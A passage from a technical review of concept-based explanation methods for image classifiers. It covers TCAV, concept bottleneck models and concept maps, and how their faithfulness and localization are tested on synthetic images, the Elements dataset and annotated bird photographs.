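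| Predicts the effect of a change | Setting the score from 1 to 0 lowers the logit by 4, as predicted, but painting the wings grey in the photograph does nothing | Met for the score, violated for the image |
| Measures the named concept | The score agrees with the label "red wing" in 95 of 100 photographs | Nearly met |
| Relies on the right region | The score depends on the head | Violated |

This CBM's concept map for wings highlights the head. The map is wrong about where the wings are, but it correctly shows where the score comes from.

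Other combinations are also possible. A vector might respond to the shape of the wing and ignore its colour, so it depends on the right region but has the wrong name. An explanation might also give a vector the right name and map but overstate its importance, for example by giving high importance to the stripe detector in a network that relies on dry grass.

In a real classifier, Akash and colleagues replaced the coefficients based on named concepts with freely fitted ones. Classification accuracy held up, but their measure of how faithfully the concepts account for the prediction fell sharply.

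### What a misplaced map shows

If the map for "red wing" highlights the head, a researcher could test whether the map or the vector's label is wrong by recolouring the head and the wings separately and measuring the concept score each time. If the score changes when the wings are recoloured, the map is wrong, which is quite possible when every cell's receptive field covers most of the image. If the score changes with the head instead, the map is right and the vector is mislabelled.

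If the score responds to both red wings and red heads, neither label is accurate, and the network may not represent the two separately. Aysel and colleagues trace some of the misplaced maps they found to concepts that naturally occur together. The earlier "sideburns" vector, which responded to beards, may be another case. This is a failure of the model if it is a CBM trained to predict "red wing", because it has learned the wrong thing. But if a network was trained only to name species, its training didn't require it to separate wings from heads, and the mistake is assuming that the network separates them.

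Depending on other regions can make a predictor right more often, which some people would consider an advantage. If a branch hides the wings, for example, a red head is a useful clue. Raman and colleagues argue that a concept prediction should reflect the presence of the concept and not things that correlate with it. Otherwise the line between concepts and class labels blurs, and the prediction becomes less robust to changes elsewhere in the image. Schmalwasser and colleagues' definition is more permissive, since a vector can predict the wings from the head as long as its errors on the task are as low as possible. They contrast their measures with work that matches image regions to concepts.

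The two sides are partly defending different claims. An inference from the bird's head can support "this bird has red wings", but not "the network detects red wings here", which is what a concept map appears to show. The region criterion is therefore necessary for the claim that concept vectors locate concepts.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct. One of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. Its output will sound like a good reason, but nothing ensures that it reflects what the model computed. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst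 case, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Concept maps can cause the same confusion. A map for "red wing" that covers the wing looks right, so a user has little reason to question it. The "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2 are active away from the animal but depend on it, so a map that correctly showed this dependence would look wrong to anyone who had seen where they were active.

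Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, human labels, or user performance. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Labels show what a model should do, but an explanation must also be faithful when the model's prediction is wrong.

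They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some inputs, and a single counterexample proves little. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. The differences between concepts in *ConceptSMILE* are a reason to ask this about particular concepts too.

### Whether explanations help people

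Researchers can test an explanation by measuring what people can do with it instead of asking for their opinion of it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this kind of test with 1,150 online participants. It covered six kinds of ordinary heatmap and no concept vectors. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images together with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, an explanation. The participant then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without explanations. The utility score is a group's accuracy over the three rounds divided by the accuracy of a group that never saw explanations.

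The researchers used three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the answers shown were wrong, so knowing about dogs did not help. The second task used leaves from two plant families that a layperson can't tell apart by shape, and the third used two species of fox that the classifier often confused. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier.

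Fel and colleagues used this procedure to test CRAFT and ACE in the experiments mentioned earlier, with 22 to 32 people per group. The table lists their utility scores alongside some from Colin and colleagues.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated heatmap (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
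| ACE concepts | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

With huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's concepts and maps correctly predicted 91%, 97% and 96% of the model's answers in the three rounds, compared with 56%, 66% and 63% for people without explanations. On the leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmaps was only 0.02, and on the foxes, people with CRAFT's explanations did worse than people with none. The figures for the group without explanations are identical in the two papers, so the comparison appears to be between people recruited for separate studies.

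Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's concepts look coherent. They showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople sets of five image crops, four from one concept and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. Experts succeeded 70% of the time and laypeople 61%, where guessing would give 20%. Splitting concepts into finer ones, by factorising the activations of an earlier layer, raised these rates to 75% and 67%, though only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. The experiment measures whether people see a common pattern in the crops and does not involve the classifier's decisions.

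The utility score comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but a high score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users of this system would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning. Colin and colleagues' design avoids this particular problem because participants predict the classifier's answers and see no explanations during the test.

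Participants can predict a classifier's outputs well even when the explanation names the wrong cause. If the classifier relies on snow and the explanation points to bare trees, their predictions will still be accurate as long as the two appear together. Each participant acts as a surrogate for the classifier, so the experiment only checks whether their predictions match its outputs on a small set of similar images.

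Low utility doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all the network's parameters would be completely faithful but useless. They also compared utility with a common faithfulness score, which measures how far the class score drops when the most important pixels are removed. The relation was weak and, if anything, negative. That could mean that faithful explanations are hard to use, or that the score measures faithfulness poorly. They suspect that heatmaps failed on the two fox species because the highlighted regions look so similar in both that knowing where to look doesn't help.

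### Human labels as a standard

Tests of a concept's name or region usually depend on human labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg's rules exclude. Colin and colleagues similarly argue that comparing a heatmap with human annotations assumes the classifier relies on the same features as people, which is often false. Kumar and Ahuja add that any fixed list of concepts may miss important parts of what the model computes.

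In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe four concepts discovered in their own networks that had no matching labels in a standard dataset of object parts. One responded to ship masts, which the annotators had not marked, and another to the blaze on a dog's face, a finer detail than the labelled parts. Of the other two, one responded to grass and one to helmets. A test against these labels would penalise all four concepts, even if the network uses them consistently. The researchers therefore propose a consistency score that needs no human labels.

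This objection is strong against using labels to decide which concepts a network has, but much weaker against using them to check whether a concept is named correctly. Someone who reads that a prediction is based on "red wing" will draw conclusions about red wings. Raman and colleagues give the example of a predictor for "red fruit" that has in fact learned "circular fruit", which makes explanations that use it incorrect. The label needed to discover this records whether a photograph contains red fruit, not whether the model should use that fact, so Jacovi and Goldberg's worry hardly applies.

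For one of their measures, Aysel and colleagues compare the weights that a post-hoc CBM gives a concept across all classes with annotators' ratings of how far the concept applies to each class. A low similarity might mean that the model learned the concept poorly. It might also mean that the model uses other features to tell the classes apart, which would not be a fault in the explanation.

The reply about names does not apply to a discovered concept that nobody has named. But once someone names it, the name needs checking. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used software to find the closest English words for some of their concepts. For one they describe as a person with a shirt, it chose "rugby", and for one they describe as limbs, it chose "flexible".

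## Tests on images whose concepts are known by construction

Researchers can draw or edit a network's training images so that only certain concepts help with the task. If the network then performs well, the researchers know a good deal about what it relies on and can check whether a concept explanation matches.

### Photographs with captions

The best early evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment of this kind by Kim and colleagues. They wrote a caption in each of a set of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on different versions of the dataset. In one version, every caption named the right class. In the others, they replaced different proportions of the captions with random words such as "rabbit". A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, but captions became less useful as more of them were random.

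The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions. High accuracy meant the network had learned to use the picture. They also computed concept vectors for both cues, using photographs of the class for the picture and captions surrounded by shuffled pixels for the caption.

The TCAV scores for the pictures followed the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, both were high whatever the proportion of random words. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

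Kim and colleagues call this an approximate ground truth. It is only approximate because removing the caption shows whether the network can classify the image from the picture alone, but not which cue it relies on when both are present. A network that had learned both cues could rely on the caption whenever there was one and still classify images accurately without it.

Another experiment tested whether saliency maps show people how much a network relies on the picture and how much on the caption. Fifty online workers looked at photographs and heatmaps from one of two networks, one trained with no random captions and the other with only random captions. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They picked the more important cue 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The workers saw no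 TCAV scores, so the study shows that people misread these heatmaps, but not that they would have done better with TCAV.

De Santis and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two cues in direct conflict. They replaced the captions with randomly placed tags, each a letter in a coloured square: Z for zebras, T for taxis and C for cucumbers. They trained five networks, varying the share of tagged training images from 0 to 100%. Each network then classified photographs with the wrong tag, such as a cucumber marked T. Networks trained on more tagged images made more errors, and most of the cucumbers were mistaken for taxis.

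In this version TCAV did much worse. Its scores were right for the network trained without tags. For the others, they were high for both the object and the tag, even as the networks came to depend more on the tag. Because TCAV ignores the size of the slopes, it could detect that both cues helped but not which one helped more. The researchers' own measure of concept importance, which does use size, followed the change closely. *Best of both worlds* (2021) also takes size into account, by combining concept vectors with integrated gradients, and reports better agreement with the ground truth than plain TCAV on two synthetic datasets.

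The tags also showed that researchers can control the images without fully controlling what a network learns. The network trained with a tag on every image did not use the Z. It labelled any image without a C or a T "zebra", which worked just as well. A researcher who assumed that the network used all three tags would have wrongly faulted an explanation that gave the Z no importance.

### The Elements dataset

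In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues use a synthetic dataset they made, called Elements, in which each image contains four objects. In the standard version, each object has one of six colours, one of five shapes and one of three textures, and its size, brightness and position vary. The classes are combinations of two or three of these properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". An image belongs to every class for which it contains a matching object.

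This design gives a network few shortcuts. It can't recognise "striped triangles" by finding stripes and a triangle separately, because the stripes may be on a square. Because every combination has its own class, the network has to distinguish all the colours, shapes and textures. A small convolutional network with six layers reached 99.98% accuracy on images it had not been trained on. For the class "striped triangles", the TCAV scores should therefore be high for "striped" and "triangle", and low or not significantly different from chance for any other concept.

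The researchers use the dataset to study three ways in which concept vectors can mislead. For each concept, they learn 30 vectors, each with different random negative images. The positive images for "red" contain four red objects of random shapes and textures. As a baseline, they also learn vectors from two sets of random images, and these vectors usually give an average TCAV score close to 0.5. Schmalwasser and colleagues later used the dataset to test post-hoc concept bottleneck models (CBMs).

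### Stripes on the left

The first problem is the uneven weighting of positions in vectors learned from the full grid of activations. If v_p is the part of the vector that belongs to grid position p, and v_p,k its entry for channel k, then

spatial norm at p = ‖v_p‖ = √(Σ_k v_p,k²)

To see why this length matters, let g_p be the part of the gradient at the same position. The directional derivative behind the TCAV score is then a sum over positions:

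S(x) = Σ_p g_p · v_p

If the norm at p is close to zero, that position adds almost nothing to S(x), even if the class output depends heavily on the activations there. The plain average of the entries of v_p would be a worse measure of the position's effect on S(x), because large positive and negative entries can cancel in the average but still affect the derivative.

Nicolson and colleagues learned one set of vectors from images with the concept only on the left, and another from images with it only on the right. The vectors had large norms roughly where the concept had been in the probe images. In photographs they could not move the stripes, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges, and the large norms again appeared roughly where the image was still visible.

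Ordinary probe images can cause a milder version of the same problem. In a network trained on ImageNet, each vector for "striped" had an uneven pattern of norms that changed with the random negative images, and only the average over many vectors was even. A map drawn from one such vector will therefore have brighter and darker areas that come partly from the choice of negatives.

The researchers then used this dependence on location to examine new classes, such as "striped triangles on the left", for which a network has to take position into account. The vectors for "striped left" and "triangle left" had high TCAV scores for this class, as did the ordinary vectors for "striped" and "triangle". The scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. These results correctly reflect the class's dependence on position, which a single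 TCAV score for "striped" would not have revealed. A vision transformer trained on the same task also gave different scores for left and right, but the differences were much smaller.

This result supports the claim that concept vectors can faithfully explain decisions, but not the claim that they can locate concepts. A "striped left" vector helps test whether stripes on the left would raise a class's output. It does not find the stripes in a new photograph, because the person who chose the probe images also chose the location. A concept map needs a pooled vector, which does not depend on location.

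### Finding a shape in a new image

Lucieri and colleagues tested location more directly, using drawn images in which they knew where each concept was. The images imitate the structure of skin lesions. In each one, a large shape on a black background contains several smaller shapes, which can overlap. There are ten kinds of small shape, and their combinations determine the class. For example, a hexagon and a star together indicate the first class. Each small shape has a mask, which is the smallest circle that encloses it.

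The researchers trained three networks to predict the class and learned a vector for each small shape from separate images. They then made maps in two ways. In the first, they moved a black patch across the image and recorded how the concept score changed. In the second, they used gradients to trace the vector's most important entries back to the pixels. They compared the top 2% of each map with the mask.

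The patch method found 68% of the masked area on average, and over 80% for most of the concepts that determine the class. Two versions of the gradient method found 38% and 36%, and their maps often highlighted other small shapes. All three used the same vectors, so the difference must come from how each method turned them into maps. The patch maps were still imprecise, with a best IoU of 26%. The 30-pixel patch makes these maps coarse, and marking a fixed 2% of the image also limits how well they can fit small shapes.

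The network with the best maps separated the concepts least accurately, averaging 73%, while the network with the worst maps separated them most accurately, averaging 86%. The paper's text gives the opposite ranking, so the figures may contain an error. If they are correct, high accuracy on probe images is a poor guide to whether a vector can locate its concept.

The tagged photographs give some further support to the location claim. In De Santis and colleagues' examples, the maps for the network trained with tags on every image located the T and C tags but located the objects poorly. The maps for the network trained without tags located the objects and not the tags. Each tag was placed at random, so the network could not have learned to expect it in one part of the image.

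The researchers also asked GPT-5, a language model that accepts images, to judge from an explanation whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right 98% of the time with their concept explanations, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with integrated gradients. But their explanations include an importance number for each concept, which the heatmaps lack, so the result is weak evidence about whether the concept maps alone were clearer.

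### Red triangles

The second problem in Elements is entanglement, where a vector named after one concept also represents another. Nicolson and colleagues created it deliberately by training the same kind of network on three versions of a simpler dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be green or blue. In the third, all triangles and no other objects were red.

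The cosine similarity of two concept vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the first version, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In the second they were slightly similar, and in the third they were nearly as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept. The vectors for red, green and blue, which exclude each other, had negative similarities even in the first version, so the "red" vector partly means "not green" and "not blue".

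The association changed the TCAV scores for "striped triangles". With the first dataset, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers, but with the second, "red" also scored high. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. The researchers conclude that the network probably does not use red and that the high score for "red" is misleading.

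A small calculation shows how this can happen. Take two activations, the first for triangles and the second for red. Suppose the output for "striped triangles" rises with the first and ignores the second, so its gradient is (1, 0). If the vector for "red" is (0.28, 0.96), then

S(x) = 1 × 0.28 + 0 × 0.96 = 0.28

If the vector for "red" tilts even slightly towards "triangle", the derivative of the output along that vector is positive for every image. "Red" then gets a TCAV score of 1, the highest possible, although the output does not depend on red at all.

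The network's perfect accuracy doesn't prove that this happened. In the second dataset, every red object is a triangle, so red is a valid clue. A network that counted red as extra evidence for a triangle would make no mistakes in the test. Only a network that required red would fail, because it would miss the green and blue triangles. Someone could test whether the network uses red by recolouring a striped red triangle and measuring the change in the logit, or by drawing a striped red square, which the dataset excludes. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* calls for this kind of intervention, which is easy in drawn images. Without one, the experiment shows that the association raised the score for red, but not how much of the increase came from the vector and how much from the network's use of red.

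Similar associations appeared in a network trained on photographs. The vector for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the probe images for "hedge" showed a hedge beside a path or road, so the similarity may come from the probe images as well as the network.

### Different answers from different layers

An analyst who uses TCAV has to choose a layer, and the answer can depend on the choice. Nicolson and colleagues first ask when vectors in two layers could have exactly the same effect. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later one. Adding a vector u in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding w in the later one if

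f(a + u) = f(a) + w for every a

The change f(a + u) − f(a) must therefore be the same wherever we start. Since w is constant, differentiating both sides gives f′(a + u) = f′(a). The slope of f has to repeat itself each time a moves by u, and integrating gives the general form

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where g repeats with period u, M is a matrix that is not zero, and b is a constant. A purely linear f satisfies this, with w = Mu.

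Most networks also contain steps that break the condition by replacing negative numbers with zero. Adding 2 to an activation of 3 raises the result by 2. Adding 2 to an activation of −1 raises it by only 1, and adding 2 to −5 doesn't change it. No single w matches all three cases. A network could in principle approximate a repeating function, but the researchers think its period is unlikely to match a concept vector.

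The condition demands exact agreement for every possible activation, so real networks unsurprisingly fail it, and the size of the mismatch matters more. In a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the researchers added small steps along the vectors for "striped" in two layers and measured the mismatch. It was smaller than for random vectors but larger than for a vector optimised to match, which still left some mismatch. The vectors in different layers are therefore related but not interchangeable.

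To see how often this affects conclusions, the researchers define a consistency score. Let q be the share of layers in which a concept's TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. Then

consistency = |2q − 1|

The score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they are evenly split. If seven of eight layers agree, it is 0.75. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If a coin toss decided the direction at each of the eight ImageNet layers, the mean would be about 0.27. The layers usually agree, but 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and 14% in ImageNet scored 0.5 or lower.

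In Elements, for example, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the output for the class "solid red squares" at the fourth layer and lower it at the fifth. The linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at both layers, so accuracy could not be used to decide which result to trust. The positive influence must be misleading, because by design a cross in this dataset is not a square. With photographs, there is often no such check. In the ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to favour both "tiger" and "leopard" at one late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity.

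Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, attribute much of the instability to the linear classifier used to learn the vector. They replace it with a method from *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), which for two groups of images amounts to taking the difference between the groups' averages. In a ResNet-50 trained to detect melanoma, this reduced the average standard deviation of the TCAV scores across repeated runs from 0.27 to 0.11. A ResNet-50 showed no improvement on Lucieri and colleagues' drawn shapes.

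They also measure how closely each layer's TCAV scores match those at the pooled layer just before the output:

agreement = 1 − average over concepts of |TCAV score at the layer − TCAV score at the pooled layer|

Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before pooling, but it was lower in layers further from pooling. On the drawn shapes, one network's agreement fell from 0.96 at the layer nearest pooling to 0.24 at the fourth nearest. On ImageNet, the older linear classifier usually gave better agreement than the new method, and the researchers recommend it there. The choice of classifier therefore explains only part of the inconsistency.

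The pooled layer is also an odd standard because, in these image networks, only a linear step separates it from the logits, so the gradient for a class is the same for every image. If w is the list of weights for the class, then S(x) = w · v, and the TCAV score of any single vector is either 0 or 1. Aslam and colleagues use this to compute scores quickly, while Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their tests on Elements and ImageNet. The constant gradient may also have contributed to TCAV's failure on the tagged photographs. De Santis and colleagues measured concept importance at the last layer before pooling. If they computed the TCAV scores there too, with only a linear step after the pooling, a single vector could not have shown a gradual shift from object to tag.

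### From drawn shapes to skin lesions

With Elements, researchers know which concepts the network uses, which they rarely know with photographs. But the conditions are unusually favourable, because the concepts are simple and the network has to represent each of them clearly to do its task, unlike a network trained only to name bird species. The failures in Elements are therefore more informative than the successes. If a vector for "red" can mislead when red is a plain patch of colour, there is little reason to expect vectors for vague or overlapping concepts to do better.

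Some researchers keep control over the concepts but use more realistic images. *Navigating Neural Space* adds a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, which encourages the network to use the timestamp as a shortcut. It also brightens 20% of the hand x-rays in one class, a concept with no specific location in the image. Finally, it uses ten classes of computer-drawn birds, each defined by a single part, such as the wings or the beak.

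Nicolson and colleagues also examined their three concerns in a medical case modelled on a skin-cancer study by Yan and colleagues (2023). They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and learned vectors for 12 clinical concepts labelled by experts, such as irregular streaks. They also learned vectors for three features that should not affect a diagnosis: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. Unlike with Elements, nobody knows what this network should rely on, so the researchers could only look for warning signs.

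With random skin images as negatives, the linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were right only 50 to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised accuracy to 60 to 75%. The classifiers for rulers, dark corners and dark borders reached 80 to 90%, perhaps because these features are visually simpler.

With the new negatives, concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, often had the most similar vectors, which did not happen with random negatives. The researchers suspect that the shared negative images are the cause. Both vectors point away from lesions with no visible vascular structures, so both may partly mean "has vascular structures" instead of distinguishing regular from irregular ones. They conclude that neither set of clinical vectors gives interpretable TCAV scores.

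The scores looked plausible with either set of negatives. Many were consistent across layers, and the irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Aslam and colleagues also used negative images that lacked the feature when testing concepts from the same medical collection. In their ResNet-50, the last five layers before pooling all had an agreement of at least 0.88. Agreement between layers cannot show that a vector represents the concept it is named after, because the same choice of negative images can affect every layer.

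The vectors for rulers and dark borders looked more trustworthy, but their results were also unclear. The spatial norms for dark borders were high mainly at the top of the image, which suggested that the probe images were unbalanced. Randomly flipping those images made the linear classifiers more accurate and more of the TCAV scores significant, but the norms remained lopsided. Results at one layer indicated that rulers make a melanoma diagnosis more likely, while results at a later layer indicated that they make it less likely. The accuracies at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, which was too little to justify preferring either result.

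## Tests against marked body parts and object regions

Researchers know where the stripes are in an image they drew, but in a photograph someone has to mark the place by hand. Annotators marked the positions of body parts in CUB's bird photographs and outlined objects and some of their parts in several collections of everyday scenes. These marks allow a direct test of whether concept vectors locate concepts, since a map for "red wing" should be brightest on the wing.

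### Whether the important concepts are in the picture

Aysel and colleagues tested a post-hoc CBM built on a ResNet-18 trained to identify species in CUB. They learned vectors for 112 concepts from the network's pooled activations, trying ten combinations of settings. The best combination used 100 positive and 100 negative images per concept. With it, the CBM identified the species correctly 59.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the network without the bottleneck.

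For their existence metric, the researchers rank the concepts for each test image by importance (score times weight) and count how many of the top l are present according to the labels:

existence = (number of the l most important concepts that are present) / l

The most important concept was present in 49.3% of test images, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". When the researchers ranked concepts by score alone, without the weights, the top concept was present in 84.3% of images, so the weights account for much of the mismatch between top concepts and images.

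Part of the gap may come from negative values. A concept's importance is its score multiplied by its weight, so it is positive when both are negative. If "white throat" has a score of −2 and a weight of −1.5, its importance is +3, meaning that the lack of a white throat counts as evidence for the redstart. This could also explain why "white back" and "mainly white", both absent, were among the redstart's top five concepts. The published examples do not show the signs, so this is only a possibility. A user who sees "white throat" listed as a reason would be misled either way, but if the signs are the cause, the fault lies in how the explanation presents the concept, not in the vector.

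The 84.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because a vector for something nearly all birds have could score high on every image, and the concept would almost always count as present. The labels are crude too. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* notes that in the usual version of the 112 concepts, all images of a species share the same labels, so a concept can count as present even when the body part is hidden.

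The global importance metric is the similarity between a concept's weights across the species and the annotators' ratings. It ranged from −0.63 for "black eye" to 0.64 for "solid tail pattern", where 1 would be ideal. This metric is weaker evidence than the other two because it can change a great deal while every prediction stays the same. Adding the same number to a concept's weights for all species shifts every logit equally, which leaves the predictions unchanged. But if nearly all species have black eyes, doing so could turn a strongly negative similarity for "black eye" into a strongly positive one.

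### Whether the map is brightest at the right place

For the location metric, Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts to one of 12 body parts and dropped the rest, which describe things like overall size or colour. They drew a CoAM map for each important concept, enlarged it to the size of the image, and checked whether the marked centre of the body part fell within the brightest region:

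location = (number of the l most important concepts whose marked point is in the brightest region) / l

They set the region to 1/12 of the image, roughly the area they allow for one body part, and then to 1/4 and 1/2. The table shows the results for the top concept under each ranking method. The last row shows the result we would expect from a randomly placed region of the same size.

| Ranking | Concept present | Point in brightest 1/12 | Point in brightest 1/4 | Point in brightest 1/2 |
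|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score × weight | 49.3% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 59.0% |
| Score alone | 84.3% | 14.9% | 39.2% | 54.5% |
| Weight alone | 39.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% | 52.3% |
| Area alone | – | 8.3% | 25% | 50% |

With concepts ranked by importance, the maps beat random placement by factors of about 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2. Even this small advantage may have little to do with the concepts, because photographers tend to put the bird near the middle of the picture, and a map that always highlighted the middle would also beat random placement.

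If the bird fills half the picture, a map that highlights 1/12 of the picture at a random place on the bird would contain the marked point one time in six (16.7%), more often than the real maps did. A fairer baseline would be a central patch of the same area, or the map of an unrelated concept for the same photograph. Without such a baseline, the results show that the maps are poor guides to body parts, but not whether they provide any information beyond the presence of a bird.

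The metric also includes concepts that are absent from the image. If the vector for "white throat" correctly gives a black throat a strongly negative score, the throat will be the darkest part of the map, and the metric will count this as a failure. This can't explain most of the failures, though. Ranking by score alone raises the share of concepts that are present from 49.3% to 84.3%, but location results improve only slightly for the two smaller regions and get worse for the largest.

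Any single result has other limits. A wing is large, so a map that highlights its tip can miss the marked centre. If the last grid is 7 by 7, 1/12 of the map is only about four cells. The researchers call their matching of concepts to body parts a "best guess" and consider it debatable whether CoAM captures a concept's location at all. These problems matter less when the region covers half the image, but the marked point was still in the darker half 41% of the time.

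The test covers one network and one way of building a CBM. The researchers' examples show different kinds of failure. The map for "grey leg" was too broad, covering a nuthatch's whole body, while the map for "blue crown" was in the wrong place, highlighting an area around the leg of another bird.

### Map peaks in eight networks

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of CBM on eight networks. They cropped the photographs to the bird and counted a concept only where it was present. For each concept map, they drew a box 90 pixels wide around the brightest point. The map passed if the marked body part was inside the box. The score was the pass rate for each concept, averaged over all concepts.

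If the images are the usual 224 pixels wide, the box covers about 16% of the picture, so a randomly placed peak would pass at most about 16% of the time. The table shows the range of scores.

| Model | Five convolutional networks | Three transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CBM trained on concept labels | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Prototype model | 43.2–47.2% | 30.2–34.7% |
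| Prototype model with alignment training | 62.8–70.5% | 42.4–47.2% |

Most of the maps failed in both tests, but the post-hoc CBM did better here than in Aysel and colleagues' test. It scored 34.1% on a ResNet-18, compared with an estimated 23% for a region of this size, found by interpolating between their figures. The two results don't conflict, because the tests differ in cropping, choice of concepts and method of drawing maps.

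Aysel and colleagues expected a CBM trained on concept labels for each image to do better on their benchmark than a post-hoc CBM, but in Huang and colleagues' test, the CBM trained on concept labels did worse than the post-hoc CBM on all five convolutional networks. Shared labels may be the reason. If all images of a species have the same labels, any feature that identifies the species helps predict all its concepts, and training adjusts the whole network to use such features. Species accuracy did not reflect the difference. On the ResNet-18, it was 77.2% for the CBM trained on concept labels and 77.3% for the post-hoc CBM.

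Huang and colleagues suspect that average pooling causes the misplaced maps, because it mixes activations from different parts of the bird before the model predicts any concept. Their model skips this step. It learns 2,000 prototypes, which are vectors meant to represent local patterns. It compares each prototype with every grid position, keeps only the best match, and predicts concepts from these matches. This improved the scores, but on one network, DenseNet-121, the post-hoc CBM scored 46.4% and the prototype model 45.9%, so average pooling can't be the whole explanation.

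The last row of the table adds three training goals. One keeps the similarities between positions in the deepest grid close to those in an earlier layer. Another makes the grid flip or rotate when the image does. The third pulls together the maps of concepts that belong to the same body part and pushes the others apart.

The training uses no marked positions, but the third goal uses knowledge of which concepts share a body part. This goal also acts directly on the maps, so it might improve them without changing what the predictions depend on. To check this, the researchers blacked out the body parts. Concept accuracy fell considerably more in the model trained with the three goals than in the one trained without them, so the goals had also changed what the predictions depend on.

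On transformers, the older CBMs did no better than random peaks, possibly because Huang and colleagues made the maps with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM designed for convolutional networks. The basic prototype model, which computes its maps differently, scored 30 to 35% on the same transformers. The patch tokens may therefore contain more local information than Grad-CAM++ shows, although training with prototypes may also have changed the tokens.

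### Vectors fitted to outlines

Vectors learned from outlines generally produce better maps. Motzkus and colleagues compared three kinds of vector in two object detectors, using outlines from Broden for concepts such as "ear", "eye" and "wheel". They tested ordinary concept vectors, vectors based on the difference between group averages, and Net2Vec vectors, which learn from the outlines. They then traced relevance through each vector back to the pixels and measured how much of it was in the right place:

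localization = positive relevance inside the outline / all positive relevance

Net2Vec scored highest for most concepts at each concept's best layer. The vectors based on averages scored much lower in most layers, and their maps often included other parts of the object and background that tends to appear with the concept. For "plant", however, the average-based vectors did best. All three kinds of vectors used the same networks and mapping method, so the differences come from the vectors.

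Net2Vec's advantage is expected because it is trained for the kind of match that the test measures. The results for ordinary vectors are more informative. The researchers included only concepts that a linear classifier could recognise in probe images with over 85% accuracy, but layers where the classifier was more accurate did not reliably give better maps. For Net2Vec, better overlap with the outlines in held-out images was associated with better maps.

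A vector learned from outlines may not represent the concept in general. Motzkus and colleagues sorted images by how much the detector relied on "wheel". Images with similar values tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation, on similar vehicles. They conclude that the vectors capture particular appearances of a wheel more than the concept itself.

Learning from image segments is less demanding. *ConEx* learns each vector from 100 segments that contain the concept and 100 that contain other concepts. Using segments removes much of the background from the positive examples.

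Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, supervise part of an SAE with masks from a segmentation model. They trained it on facial concepts, rebuilt a network's activations from these concepts alone, and compared the errors:

localization ratio = error in the background / error in the face

A ratio above 1 means that the concepts describe the face better than the background. In three layers of a ResNet-18, the ratio was 1.40 to 1.47, compared with about 1.0 for a method trained only on whether each concept is present. This shows that the facial concepts can be located as a group, but not that the "beard" concept marks the beard instead of the eyes. The researchers left out the deeper layers, from which post-hoc CBMs usually learn their vectors, because activations there mix information from across the image.

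### Whole objects and smaller concepts

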